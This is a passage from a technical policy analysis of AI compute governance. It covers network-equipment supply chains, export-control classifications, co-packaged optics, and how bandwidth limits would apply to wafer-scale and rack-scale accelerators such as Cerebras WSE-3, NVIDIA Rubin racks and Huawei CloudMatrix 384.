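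Encryption may create another gap. NVIDIA is adding encryption to its links, and in some cases even the operator cannot read the keys, so neither the operator nor the inspector could recover the content from a tap. Most other accelerators leave their internal traffic unencrypted. Encryption does not affect a simple limiter, which can count encrypted bytes as easily as unencrypted ones.

### Who makes the equipment?

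The United States can restrict access to advanced AI chips because a few US companies design most of them. It has similar leverage over some types of network equipment, but its leverage over others is weak.

| Equipment | Prominent makers | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters and DPUs | NVIDIA, Broadcom and AMD in the US; Huawei in China | Cloud services, storage, security |
| Packet switches and their chips | Broadcom, NVIDIA, Cisco and Marvell in the US; Huawei in China | Almost every data centre and office network |
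| Plug-in optical modules | Innolight and Eoptolink in China; Coherent in the US | Data-centre and telecoms links |
| Optical circuit switches | Google for its own use; Lumentum and Coherent in the US | Rerouting around faults, network testing |

US companies are strongest in chips for fast packet switches. A developer building a large cluster outside China would have few alternatives to US products. Huawei is the main obstacle to controlling supply within China. It designs accelerators, adapters and switches, and in 2025 it introduced CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of its accelerators through optical links and its own network. Its chips may be less efficient than American ones, but export limits would not remove the equipment Huawei can already supply.

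The US partly depends on China for optical modules, because Chinese companies are among the largest suppliers to American data centres. Many of their modules contain signal-processing chips from Broadcom or Marvell, which gives the US some influence over Chinese production. But if the US restricted those chips, China could restrict the finished modules. Some module designs leave out the signal-processing chip, but they place stricter demands on the devices at each end.

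Open standards make suppliers easier to replace, because a buyer who loses access to one company's switch can look for another that follows the same standard. Cisco advertises its switches and AMD's adapters as ready for Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI networks, and AMD now also offers an open link for scale-up networks. But standards also help inspectors install limiters, because the same device could work with accelerators from several manufacturers.

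Optical circuit switches have the fewest ordinary uses of the four, and few companies make them, so their sales might be the easiest to track. But developers don't need them to build a large cluster, since packet switches can do the same job. A shortage would be a bigger problem for inspectors than for developers, and Cankaya lists the supply of these switches as a possible bottleneck for sampling taps.

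### How export rules treat it

The US export control that comes closest to covering AI networks is much older than today's AI clusters. Entry 4A003.g of the Commerce Control List, as of 2025, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external connections that carry more than 2 GB/s per link in one direction. The EU's dual-use list has an entry with the same threshold because both lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among more than 40 countries.

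Ordinary adapters and cables can exceed the entry's speed threshold without falling under the entry. The threshold of two gigabytes per second equals 16 Gb/s, and a 400 Gb/s adapter is 25 times as fast. But the entry covers only equipment specially designed for combining computers. It also excludes passive equipment, "network access controllers" (the rules' term for interfaces to a shared network), and internal connections such as backplanes.

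Exporters more often classify network equipment under the telecommunications entries, such as 5A991, or the entries for products with encryption, such as 5A002 and 5A992. Regulators did not write these entries to distinguish AI clusters from other networks. The main entry for AI chips, 3A090, does not cover most switch chips because it is based on arithmetic performance, and switches do very little of the relevant kind of arithmetic.

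Fast switch chips meet the 150 GB/s threshold in entry 3A991.p, which covers them unless a more specific entry applies. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, for example, can forward 51.2 Tb/s, or 12,800 GB/s counting both directions. But that entry carries only anti-terrorism controls. The separate US rule on supercomputers in China reaches further, because it also applies to chips in such lightly controlled categories when an exporter knows they are for a supercomputer. However, it is difficult for an exporter to know the final use of a part that almost any data centre might order.

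According to Ansari, a 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gb/s of networking. The order did not restrict any equipment, and the reports would have relied on the companies' own figures. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

### The Mellanox conditions

China has already required NVIDIA to keep supplying network equipment as well as chips. In April 2020 NVIDIA completed its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company that made InfiniBand switches and adapters, for about $7 billion. China's competition authority had approved the deal on the condition that NVIDIA keep supplying GPUs and Mellanox equipment to the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. NVIDIA also could not force customers to buy the two together, and it had to keep both compatible with other companies' products.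 After six years, it could apply to have these conditions lifted.

A US ban on InfiniBand exports would conflict with the supply condition. NVIDIA would have to obey US law, so the condition wouldn't guarantee that Chinese buyers received the equipment, but it would give China legal grounds to retaliate. In September 2025 the authority announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had violated competition law in connection with the deal. Two months later the White House said that China would end its investigations of US chip companies as part of a trade truce.

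The compatibility condition may matter more to the design of a control. If NVIDIA's network equipment works with other companies' accelerators, a Chinese developer can combine it with domestic chips. Restricting GPUs alone does not prevent this, which is an argument for controlling network equipment as well.

### Would slower equipment be enough?

The case for controlling networking equipment separately is strongest for the fastest products. Few offices or hospitals need 800 Gb/s adapters for each processor, so a rule limited to such products would leave most ordinary data centres unaffected. Large cloud companies would still object, since they also use fast switches to carry storage and customer traffic.

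Separate control is difficult mainly because training doesn't need the fastest products for every kind of traffic. In the Llama example, data parallelism between pods needs about 8 Gb/s per GPU if the switches add up the gradients. Eight GPUs sharing one 100 Gb/s adapter have 12.5 Gb/s each, so equipment at the threshold of the revoked US order would be enough for this traffic.

Mixture-of-experts models would slow down more. At 100 Gb/s per GPU instead of 400, DeepSeek's exchange with its experts would take about 30 seconds, longer than a whole training step took. But a buyer could install four 100 Gb/s adapters in place of one 400 Gb/s adapter. The extra ports, cables and power would raise costs but wouldn't set a firm limit on cluster size.

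A sales threshold low enough to prevent this would have to cover equipment that ordinary servers have used for years. At a declared site, an inspector can let the operator keep that equipment and restrict only the few connections that leave each pod. For Cankaya's data centre with 200,000 GPUs in pods of 256, the inspector would check just under 800 pods instead of at least 200,000 adapters, if every GPU has its own.

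## What changes when optical links move into the chip package?

In most of today's data centres, an inspector can slow the connection out of a pod by replacing an optical module with a slower one. Co-packaged optics removes this option by putting the optical transmitters and receivers inside the package of a switch or processor, so that fibre runs straight to the chip. Inspectors can still reach the fibres and, in many designs, the lasers, so limits can continue to work at inspected sites. A limit meant to work without inspections would have to be built into the chip.

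### Why copper runs short

Electrical signals fade over shorter distances as data rates rise. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, estimate that a passive copper cable reaches about one metre at 224 Gb/s per lane and expect tens of centimetres at 448 Gb/s. Copper also takes up space. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, count more than 5,000 copper cables in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, totalling 3.2 km. Space at the edge of the chip is also scarce, because computing power grows with the chip's area while most electrical connections sit along its perimeter, where they compete with memory for room.

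Engineers compare links by energy used per bit, in picojoules (pJ). Bernadskiy and colleagues give the example of a GPU with 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth, where each extra picojoule per bit adds 14.4 watts to the power draw.

Plug-in optical modules reach much further than copper, but they waste energy because the electrical signal must first cross the circuit board to the front panel. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* gives the loss on that path as up to 22 decibels at 200 Gb/s. At that loss, less than 1% of the signal's power arrives, and the electronics need extra power to reconstruct the data. Moving the optics into the package cuts the loss to about 4 decibels, so roughly 40% of the signal's power arrives. NVIDIA says this reduces the power per interface from 30 watts to as little as 9.

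In NVIDIA's design, a separate laser module sends steady light into the package through a fibre. Microscopic rings of silicon vary the light's brightness to encode data, and detectors turn incoming light back into electrical signals. Together these parts form an optical engine.

| Link | pJ per bit, Kohli and Teissier | pJ per bit, Bernadskiy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passive copper, up to 1 m | 5 | about 5 |
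| Plug-in module with signal processor | 13.5 | 21 |
| Plug-in module without one | 10 | 13 |
| Co-packaged optics, current type | about 8 | 12 |
| Ayar Labs' optical engine | under 5 | no figure |
| Lightmatter's stacked optics | no figure | 4.3 |

The two papers differ mainly because they assume different electronics at each end of the link. Each also favours a particular technology. Bernadskiy and colleagues work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links, and Kohli and Teissier argue for arrays of small lasers that they expect to need about 2 pJ per bit. But both papers show that copper still uses less energy than the co-packaged optics now in production for links of up to one metre.

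### Optics in switches and in accelerators

Switches with co-packaged optics are on the market. NVIDIA describes a Quantum-X InfiniBand switch with 144 ports of 800 Gb/s each, or 115.2 Tb/s in total. Lambda, a cloud company, has used such switches to connect more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec. NVIDIA's Ethernet version, Spectrum-X Photonics, carries up to 409.6 Tb/s and was in full production by August 2026, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers*.

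Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* reports that Broadcom was still shipping its 51.2 Tb/s switch in limited quantities in July. Broadcom (2025) has announced a switch with twice that capacity. In a test by Meta, Broadcom's co-packaged ports ran for a million device-hours without a link dropping out, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Unveils 102.4 Tbps “Davisson” CPO Switch for AI Clusters*.

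In all these products, the accelerator still has only electrical connections. The fibre from the switch usually ends at a network adapter, which can keep using a plug-in module.

Optical links in the accelerator's own package would go further, but they have not reached volume production. Ayar Labs (2026) demonstrated a server in which eight optical engines gave each accelerator more than 100 Tb/s. Even if that figure counts both directions, it is more than three times Rubin's NVLink rate. In December 2026, Ayar Labs and MediaTek (2026) announced that they had completed the designs of several engines for manufacture. The first chips for customers to test were still to come.

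Lightmatter's chief executive expects samples and small shipments of co-packaged optics in 2027 and large volumes from late 2028, according to UDN's *Lightmatter 揭 CPO 放量時程 日月光、創意參與矽光子布局*. Near-packaged optics, which sits on the circuit board beside the package, should come first, as a Marvell executive also predicts in UDN's *AI 下一戰轉向光互連 邁威爾：NPO 2027至2028年進市場*.

Analysts disagree about where NVIDIA will put optical links in Feynman, the GPU generation due in 2028. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* expects optics on the GPU package. *Nvidia*, a roadmap analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), expects copper from the GPU to the switch and optics only in the switch package, but warns that the plan could easily change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*, NVIDIA's chief executive has promised both copper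 and co-packaged optical versions of the scale-up network, which is compatible with either forecast.

### What an inspector can still remove

Optical parts built into a chip package can sometimes be removed. NVIDIA puts the optical engines of its Quantum-X switch in sockets but solders those of Spectrum-X to the package. In both switches, technicians can detach the fibres and replace the laser modules.

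Other companies want the engines themselves to be removable. In September 2026 the Open CPX MSA Group, an industry alliance, published a specification for modules of 6.4 and 7.2 Tb/s that plug into sockets in or next to the package. Operators also have reason to want this, because a fault in a soldered engine could mean replacing an expensive chip. *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (Yi and Wilkerson, 2026) lists ease of servicing among the factors that will decide whether the technology spreads. Inspectors can also count modules that are removable.

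The laser module could serve as a new point of control. One module in a Quantum-X switch feeds 32 outgoing lanes of 200 Gb/s, or eight ports, so the whole switch needs 18 modules. An inspector who removed 17 of them would leave eight ports able to send data. The other ports could still receive data, because receiving needs no laser. In principle, this would suit the exception that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggested for loading models, in which data may enter a pod quickly but not leave it. But ordinary network protocols rely on replies, so the pod would need a slow return channel, and engineers would have to test the arrangement.

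An operator could get around this control by buying spare laser modules, which follow a standard format, so inspectors would have to seal the empty slots. Some designs also have no separate laser to remove. The arrays that Kohli and Teissier favour produce light inside the package, and the Open CPX specification allows lasers inside the module.

Removing parts is also too crude a way to set a useful bandwidth limit, because even a single 200 Gb/s lane carries 25 GB/s. That is 25 times the limit that the US government suggested in 2023 and 200,000 times the one that Scher and Thiergart proposed. An inspector would have to disconnect most of the fibres and route the rest through a separate traffic limiter. This is straightforward if the fibres carry standard Ethernet, but for a proprietary scale-up link, the chip's maker would probably have to help build the limiter.

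### Fibres that leave the rack

So far, copper's short reach has limited the size of scale-up networks without any regulation. A copper cable works only over a metre, so the network can't extend far beyond one rack, and a rule could treat the rack as a pod. Optical links remove this limit. Huawei already joins 384 accelerators across racks with plug-in optical modules, and NVIDIA plans to join eight 72-GPU racks into a single NVLink network of 576 GPUs. Patel and colleagues expect NVIDIA to build only a few of these systems, for testing, with copper inside the racks and switches with co-packaged optics between them.

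The scale-up and scale-out networks will still differ in performance. Bernadskiy and colleagues put scale-up networks at a delay of 100 to 250 nanoseconds and a rate of more than 12.8 Tb/s per GPU, and scale-out networks at 2 to 10 microseconds and 1.6 Tb/s per GPU. But an inspector will no longer be able to tell them apart by where the cables run, because both will run over fibre between racks.

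If the regulator counted NVIDIA's 576-GPU system as one pod instead of eight, each pod could do eight times as much training without using a restricted link. The system has more than twice as many accelerators as the largest set in the government's 2023 suggestion. In the version that Patel and colleagues describe, inspectors could split the system into eight pods of 72 by disconnecting the fibres between the racks, but the operator would lose the larger system it had paid for.

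Developers would have a strong incentive to resist interconnect limits. Lightmatter simulated the training of mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters and found that its optical links would make training 2.7 times faster than copper. The company was testing its own product, but some speedup is plausible because a larger fast network keeps more of the heavy traffic between experts off the slower links.

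The reach of a built-in link depends on its light source. Kohli and Teissier give a reach of several kilometres for silicon photonics (the type NVIDIA uses), about 150 metres for fast laser arrays in ordinary fibre, and 30 metres for tiny LEDs. A regulator could favour the shorter-range types, but thousands of accelerators fit within even 30 metres.

Optical scale-up networks also leave more fibres to check. Lightmatter's chief executive estimates that they may need 10 to 100 times as many as scale-out networks. Each fibre can also carry more, because Lightmatter sends up to 16 colours of light through one fibre, totalling 1.8 Tb/s, or 224 GB/s. The Llama pod of 128 H100s needed 130 GB/s each way to exchange gradients for ordinary data parallelism, so one overlooked pair of fibres could carry all of that traffic.

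### A limit set at the factory

At a site without inspectors, nobody can make the operator disconnect fibres or install a limiter. If a government allows accelerators with built-in optics to be exported to such a site, the manufacturer would have to limit their bandwidth before the sale. It could leave out some optical engines or permanently disable lanes, much as NVIDIA did with NVLink to create the A800 and H800.

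This brings back the drawbacks of a chip rule, which slows the links of small and large buyers alike. A regulator also can't tighten the limit after the sale. Disabling lanes can't produce a strict limit, because even one lane is far too fast. The manufacturer would need to build a rate limiter into the electronics, the version Ansari considers speculative.

Kohli and Teissier describe arrays with extra lasers that take over when others fail. A manufacturer would have to disable these spares too, or the buyer might be able to use them to get around the limit.

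### Would fewer makers make control easier?

Co-packaged optics arguably helps regulators because fewer companies can make it. NVIDIA has named five manufacturing partners for its Spectrum-X switch: TSMC makes the photonic chips, SPIL packages them, Lumentum makes the lasers, TFC Communication assembles the laser modules, and Foxconn builds the switch. Ayar Labs and MediaTek also rely on TSMC. A government with influence over TSMC could therefore affect several competing designs at once, whereas many of the plug-in modules in use today come from Chinese companies.

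This concentration may not last. The Open CPX alliance wants to end dependence on single suppliers. It has six founding members and about 40 contributing companies, including firms from Shanghai and Chengdu. NVIDIA, Broadcom and AMD belong to another standards group for optical links. That group formed in March 2026, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule*. Lightmatter uses several foundries and packaging companies for its standard products.

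A buyer cut off from co-packaged optics could also use plug-in modules instead. These are still improving, and NVIDIA and Cisco are planning a new kind that will carry up to 12.8 Tb/s. According to Bernadskiy and colleagues, a GPU with 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth would need 302 watts for its links with conventional modules and 173 watts with current co-packaged optics. The extra power, about 130 watts per GPU, would raise the electricity bill but wouldn't prevent anyone from building a large cluster.

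The argument that a fixed fibre connector helps is more convincing. An operator can't swap a soldered engine for a faster one after an inspection. The manufacturer can document the engine's maximum rate, so an inspector can calculate a package's maximum outgoing bandwidth by counting its fibres. *Spectrum-X Photonics*, a technical reference page, lists 144 fibre connectors on a Quantum-X switch, which is few enough to seal or photograph. The inspector would still have to follow each connected fibre to its other end.

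### Where does a chip end?

The 2022 US rule counted a chip's transfer rate over "all inputs and outputs", except traffic with volatile memory. This is hard to apply to a package that contains several dies, because a link between two dies is an output of one and an input of the other. Bernadskiy and colleagues give the example of a package with four computing dies in a row, fast links between them, 16 stacks of memory, and separate dies at both ends for outside connections.

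A simpler, invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose a package has two computing dies joined by a link of 5 TB/s each way. Each die also sends and receives 0.125 TB/s through its own optical engine, so the package can exchange 0.25 TB/s each way with devices outside it.

| What counts | Total, both directions | Compared with the 2022 threshold of 0.6 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Links leaving the package | 0.5 TB/s | Below |
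| All links of one computing die | 10.25 TB/s | 17 times above |
| All links of all dies, added up | 21.5 TB/s | 36 times above |

The last total is so high because it counts every internal link at both ends. It also includes the optical engines, which contain their own chips, so it counts outgoing data three times, as they leave the computing die, enter the engine, and leave through the fibre.

A rule about clusters should count only the links that leave the package. A fixed set requires fast links inside and slow links to the outside, so counting the internal links would penalise fixed sets. The 2023 rule already adds up the computing speed of all dies in a package, so measuring bandwidth at the package's edge would be consistent with it. But the cluster rule would then also need a limit on the package itself, because a designer could move more and more of a cluster's links inside. A designer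 could do this with the optical layer that Lightmatter plans, which would lie under the whole processor and connect its dies with light.

Manufacturers' published bandwidth totals may not help. NVIDIA advertises 640 TB/s for a rack of 256 LPUs, inference processors whose design it licensed from the start-up Groq. Patel and colleagues trace this figure to 90 lanes per chip at 112 Gb/s, counted in both directions. The effective rate is 100 Gb/s per lane, which would give 576 TB/s, or 288 TB/s in one direction. All 90 lanes stay inside the rack. The advertised total omits the four additional lanes per chip that lead to other racks, which would matter most to a limit on bandwidth between racks.

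Removable parts create another loophole. The 2022 rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" a higher rate, but plugging in an optical engine or a laser is not programming. A company could therefore sell a package with empty sockets or no light source and claim a low rate. A single socket built to the Open CPX specification can carry 900 GB/s, which is more than the 2022 threshold. To close this loophole, a new rule would have to count what a package could send with every socket filled and every laser on.

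The exception for memory would also need rewriting. In 2022 it covered memory next to the processor, which no other chip could use. Marvell is now building on work by the start-up Celestial AI to develop a memory module that accelerators reach over fibre. According to TechRadar's *32 TB RAM for your GPUs*, each module has 7.2 Tb/s of optical bandwidth, and 16 modules form a 32 TB pool that up to 16 servers or accelerators can share. The racks can be 30 metres apart, according to ServerNews' *Память вскладчину*. Marvell designed the pool for inference and plans to ship samples in 2027.

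Accelerators could exchange gradients without a direct link if one wrote them to the same pool and another read them from it. The pool could hold the 812 GB of gradients from Llama 3.1 405B almost 40 times. Under the 2022 wording, this traffic might count because it passes through Marvell's controller chip, or it might not because it ends in volatile memory. Limiting the exception for volatile memory to memory that only one package can reach would remove the ambiguity.

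## How do wafer-scale and rack-scale machines fit rules written for single chips?

Rules written for single chips fit wafer-scale and rack-scale machines badly because they measure the bandwidth of a device's external links. When a manufacturer combines more computing inside one device, traffic that used to cross those links stays inside. The device can then have slow external links and still train large models. Cerebras does this with a single wafer-sized chip, while NVIDIA and Huawei do it with groups of chips that fill one or more racks.

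### A chip the size of a wafer

Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras turns almost the whole wafer into one processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine. In its stock-market prospectus, Cerebras (2026) lists the current version, the WSE-3, at 46,225 mm², with 900,000 cores and 44 GB of memory on the silicon. The WSE-3 has 58 times the area of one of the two dies in NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The founders say they wanted to keep communication on one chip because it is thousands of times faster within a chip than between chips.

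The WSE-3's listed peak speed is 125 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic (1 PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this figure applies to sparse matrices, where the chip can skip zeros, and that Cerebras has published no figure for dense matrices. The chip's speed in ordinary training is therefore lower by an unknown factor.

Cerebras puts the bandwidth between the cores at 214 petabits per second, or about 27 PB/s. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) gives 215 PB/s, eight times as much, probably because of a mix-up between bits and bytes. Each core exchanges 32-bit messages with four neighbours, so it can move at most 256 bits per clock cycle, counting both directions. Reaching 215 PB/s would therefore require a clock speed of about 7.5 GHz, which is implausible for such a chip, while 27 PB/s requires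 a plausible 0.9 GHz or so.

The wafer carries traffic internally that would have to pass between chips if it were cut into pieces the size of a GPU die. Each of the 58 pieces would hold about 15,500 cores in a square of roughly 125 by 125, so about 500 links would cross its edges. At 7.4 GB/s per link, each piece would exchange about 3.7 TB/s with its neighbours, which is more than the NVLink rate of a Rubin GPU and six times the US threshold of 2022.

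The machine built around the wafer communicates with the outside over 100 Gb/s Ethernet connections. The total reported for the machine is about 1.2 Tb/s each way, which would take twelve such connections. The calculation under the 2022 rule is then:

1.2 Tb/s ÷ 8 = 150 GB/s each way

150 GB/s × 2 = 300 GB/s in both directions

This is half the threshold of 600 GB/s. By this measure, the WSE-3 ranks below even NVIDIA's A800.

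The wafer still needs its outside connections to train a large model. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the training algorithm's records, so the wafer's 44 GB can hold fewer than 3 billion parameters. Cerebras keeps larger models in a separate memory unit. According to *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), this unit sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time, and the wafer sends back the gradients for each layer. With up to 1.2 PB of outside memory, the current system can hold models of up to 24 trillion parameters.

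A limit at the edge of the wafer would therefore affect even a single machine. The 812 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B take 5.4 seconds to enter the wafer at 150 GB/s. Under the 1 GB/s limit that the US government suggested in 2023, they would take 13.5 minutes. Each training step loads the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. If the regulator instead drew the boundary around both the wafer and its memory unit, this traffic would be internal and the limit would not apply to it.

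### How US rules classified the wafer

Cerebras was selling the previous version of its machine, the CS-2, when the bandwidth threshold applied. If the CS-2's external rate was also about 1.2 Tb/s, its chip fell under the much milder entry 3A991.p instead of the 2022 entry for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security created a matching entry, 4A994.l, for computers that contain such chips.

The October 2023 rule removed the bandwidth condition, so the wafer's speed then determined whether it was controlled. Speeds for sparse matrices don't count towards total processing performance (TPP). But even if the WSE-3's dense speed were only a hundredth of 125 PFLOPS, its TPP would be 20,000, about four times the threshold of 4,800.

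Cerebras's filings are consistent with this reading but do not prove it, so the conclusion that the 2022 entry did not cover the wafer rests on arithmetic. In the *Risk Factors* of its 2024 filing, the company traces its licence requirement to October 2023, when new rules covered "certain components" of its products. It does not give those components' classification number or discuss their earlier status. The date alone is weak evidence, because the 2022 licence requirement for AI chips applied only to China, and Cerebras's largest customer, G42, has its headquarters in the United Arab Emirates, which the Bureau added to the requirement in 2023.

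By 2024, Cerebras had a licence to send CS-2 machines to G42 in the Emirates. It did not need one for the machines it had sold to G42, because they were all in the United States or bound for sites there. Cerebras has since obtained licences that also cover the CS-3, a future CS-4 and a second customer in the Emirates. The licences require strict security measures to prevent diversion.

### Racks that work as one accelerator

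NVIDIA achieves a similar effect with separate chips. The 72 GPUs in its Vera Rubin rack connect "to behave as a single accelerator", according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes it as a single scale-up domain of 48 servers, in which every processor can reach every other. *StrataCL* (2026) reports that the machine occupies 12 racks of computing equipment.

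The table compares the Huawei machine with two generations of NVIDIA racks. The Rubin figures for speed and power come from NVIDIA, which lists 160,000 PFLOPS for a 100 MW site with 40,000 GPUs, or 4 PFLOPS and 2.5 kW per GPU. The power figure includes a share of the site's other equipment. The speed and power figures for the other two machines, and Huawei's internal bandwidth, are 2025 estimates from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Blackwell's internal bandwidth is calculated from the 1.8 TB/s per GPU listed in *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025).

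| Machine | Accelerators | 16-bit speed | Internal bandwidth, both directions | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell rack (GB200) | 72 | 180 PFLOPS | 130 TB/s | 145 kW |
| NVIDIA Rubin rack | 72 | 288 PFLOPS | 216 TB/s | 180 kW |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 PFLOPS | about 270 TB/s | 560 kW |

Huawei needs more than five times as many chips and about three times as much power to match a Rubin rack. This comparison understates Rubin's advantage, because Rubin gains most from lower precision, and its rack reaches 1,260 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. Still, a company with enough chips and electricity can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them.

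In September 2025, Huawei announced the Atlas 950, a single system of 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, planned for late 2026. Huawei gave its speed as 8,000 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, more than six times that of a Rubin rack.

### What each rule would catch

The table applies three kinds of rule to these machines, regardless of who makes them or where they are. The first two columns use the 2022 and 2023 US thresholds for single chips.

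| Machine | Bandwidth of 600 GB/s per chip | TPP of 4,800 per chip | Limit at the edge of the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Misses it: 300 GB/s | Catches it: probably above 20,000 | No effect on one machine if its memory unit is in the rack |
| NVIDIA Rubin rack | Catches it: 3,000 GB/s from NVLink alone | Catches it: 140,000 | No effect on training inside the rack |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Catches it: about 700 GB/s | Catches it: about 12,500 | Splits it into 12 groups of 32 chips |

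The bandwidth rule does not cover the device that keeps the most traffic inside one chip. It covers Huawei's chip only narrowly, and reducing that chip's link bandwidth by about 15%, a cut similar to the one Biren reportedly made, would take it below the threshold.

The speed rule catches all three machines, but only because each contains chips that exceed the threshold on their own. The US entries for computers apply when a machine contains a covered chip, whatever the chips' combined speed. About 2,000 of NVIDIA's H20s would match a Rubin rack in 16-bit arithmetic without triggering these entries.

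A limit at the edge of the rack instead restricts how racks are joined into a cluster. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that NVIDIA doubled the network bandwidth between racks from 800 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, and the number of ports from 72 to 144. A Rubin rack can therefore send out 14.4 TB/s. If the rack replaced the pod of 128 H100s in the Llama example and ran at 40% of its 16-bit speed, data parallelism would need about 290 GB/s each way, or 2% of the available bandwidth. NVIDIA could therefore slow these ports considerably without hindering this kind of training, but a limit of 1 GB/s would slow the training almost 300-fold.

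Inspectors would have more connections to deal with on the Huawei machine. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes three networks. One joins the processors inside the machine, a second connects the accelerators to other such machines, and a third links each server to the rest of the data centre through a data processing unit. A limit around the whole machine would have to cover the second and third networks. It would also have to cover the first under an alternative design in the paper, in which that network would carry traffic between machines as well.

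### A year of training inside one rack

A limit at the edge of a rack leaves the rack free to train a model on its own. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year. If a Rubin rack runs at 40% of its 16-bit speed, it can perform:

288 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about as much as the main training stage of DeepSeek-V3 used. The rack also has enough memory. Its GPUs have 20.7 TB, and DeepSeek-V3 would need about 10.7 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, plus some room for activations.

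A rack can perform more operations in a year at lower precision. At 22% of its peak 8-bit speed, the level DeepSeek reached, a Rubin rack could perform 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. NVIDIA lists a peak of 2,520 PFLOPS for 4-bit training, and 20% of that speed would give about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The 4-bit estimate is the least certain, because 4-bit training is newer and the 20% is a guess.

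A rack could therefore break some proposed limits on training without sending any gradients to other machines. With 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin rack would take about 100 days to pass the pre-training limit of 10²⁴ operations in the 2025 treaty proposal. It would take almost three years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or 14 months with 8-bit arithmetic.

Training a frontier model would take a single rack much longer. By Rahman's figures, Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-5 about 6.7 × 10²⁵. One Rubin rack would need more than four years for the first and almost eight for the second, even with 8-bit arithmetic. In four and a half months, the longest run that Rahman considers worthwhile at today's rates of progress, the rack could do about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3's main run used.

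This protection weakens as the machines grow. If NVIDIA's planned 576-GPU system used Rubin GPUs at the same 8-bit efficiency, it could perform 7 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, about as many as Rahman estimates for GPT-5. Huawei's Atlas 950 could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁵ if it reached 22% of its announced speed. An owner with many racks could also run a separate experiment on each, and an edge limit would not slow that research.

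### Die, package, board, rack or building?

The choice of boundary determines how much training a limit leaves unrestricted. The table shows this for NVIDIA's Rubin equipment, again assuming it runs at 40% of its 16-bit speed.

| Boundary | Equipment inside | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Die | Half a Rubin GPU | 2.5 × 10²² |
| Package | One GPU | 5 × 10²² |
| Board | Four GPUs in one tray | 2 × 10²³ |
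| Rack | 72 GPUs | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Building | 40,000 GPUs | 2 × 10²⁷ |

Measuring bandwidth at the edge of each die would penalise manufacturers that split a processor into several dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies joined at up to 540 GB/s, according to *StrataCL*. If that link counts, each die totals about 890 GB/s, compared with about 700 GB/s for the whole package. The same rule would favour Cerebras, because its entire wafer is one piece of silicon.

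The package is a better boundary for an export rule, because a buyer cannot easily change what is inside it. But the WSE-3 has about 29 times as much silicon as NVIDIA's B200 package, so the same limit on bandwidth into and out of a package would allow very different amounts of computing.

A bandwidth limit applied to each board would restrict the scale-up network that links the boards in a rack. Each Rubin tray has 14.4 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, according to the figure NVIDIA listed before September 2026, and needs it to work with the rest of the rack. Under a strict limit, the operator would have to run each model on a single tray's four GPUs, which have 1.15 TB of memory combined. A trillion-parameter model would barely fit at one byte per parameter, leaving little memory for users' requests. The board is therefore too small a unit for a limit meant to slow training but allow inference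 with the largest models.

The rack is large enough for most inference and easy for an inspector to recognise, but manufacturers decide what goes into it. A Rubin rack has 288 PFLOPS, while one of the 12 racks in Huawei's machine has about 25 PFLOPS. A rule set at the rack would leave NVIDIA's product intact and break up Huawei's, although the two machines have similar total speed. Racks also change quickly. Each GPU's 4-bit training speed rose 3.5-fold from Blackwell to Rubin while the number of GPUs per rack stayed the same, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

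A boundary around the building would be the least intrusive for operators, since inspectors would only have to check the outside connections. It would also be the least restrictive, because companies could still train frontier models inside one building, though they could not combine several buildings for a larger run. A site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs could perform about 30 times as many operations in a year as Rahman estimates for GPT-5, without exchanging gradients with any other site.

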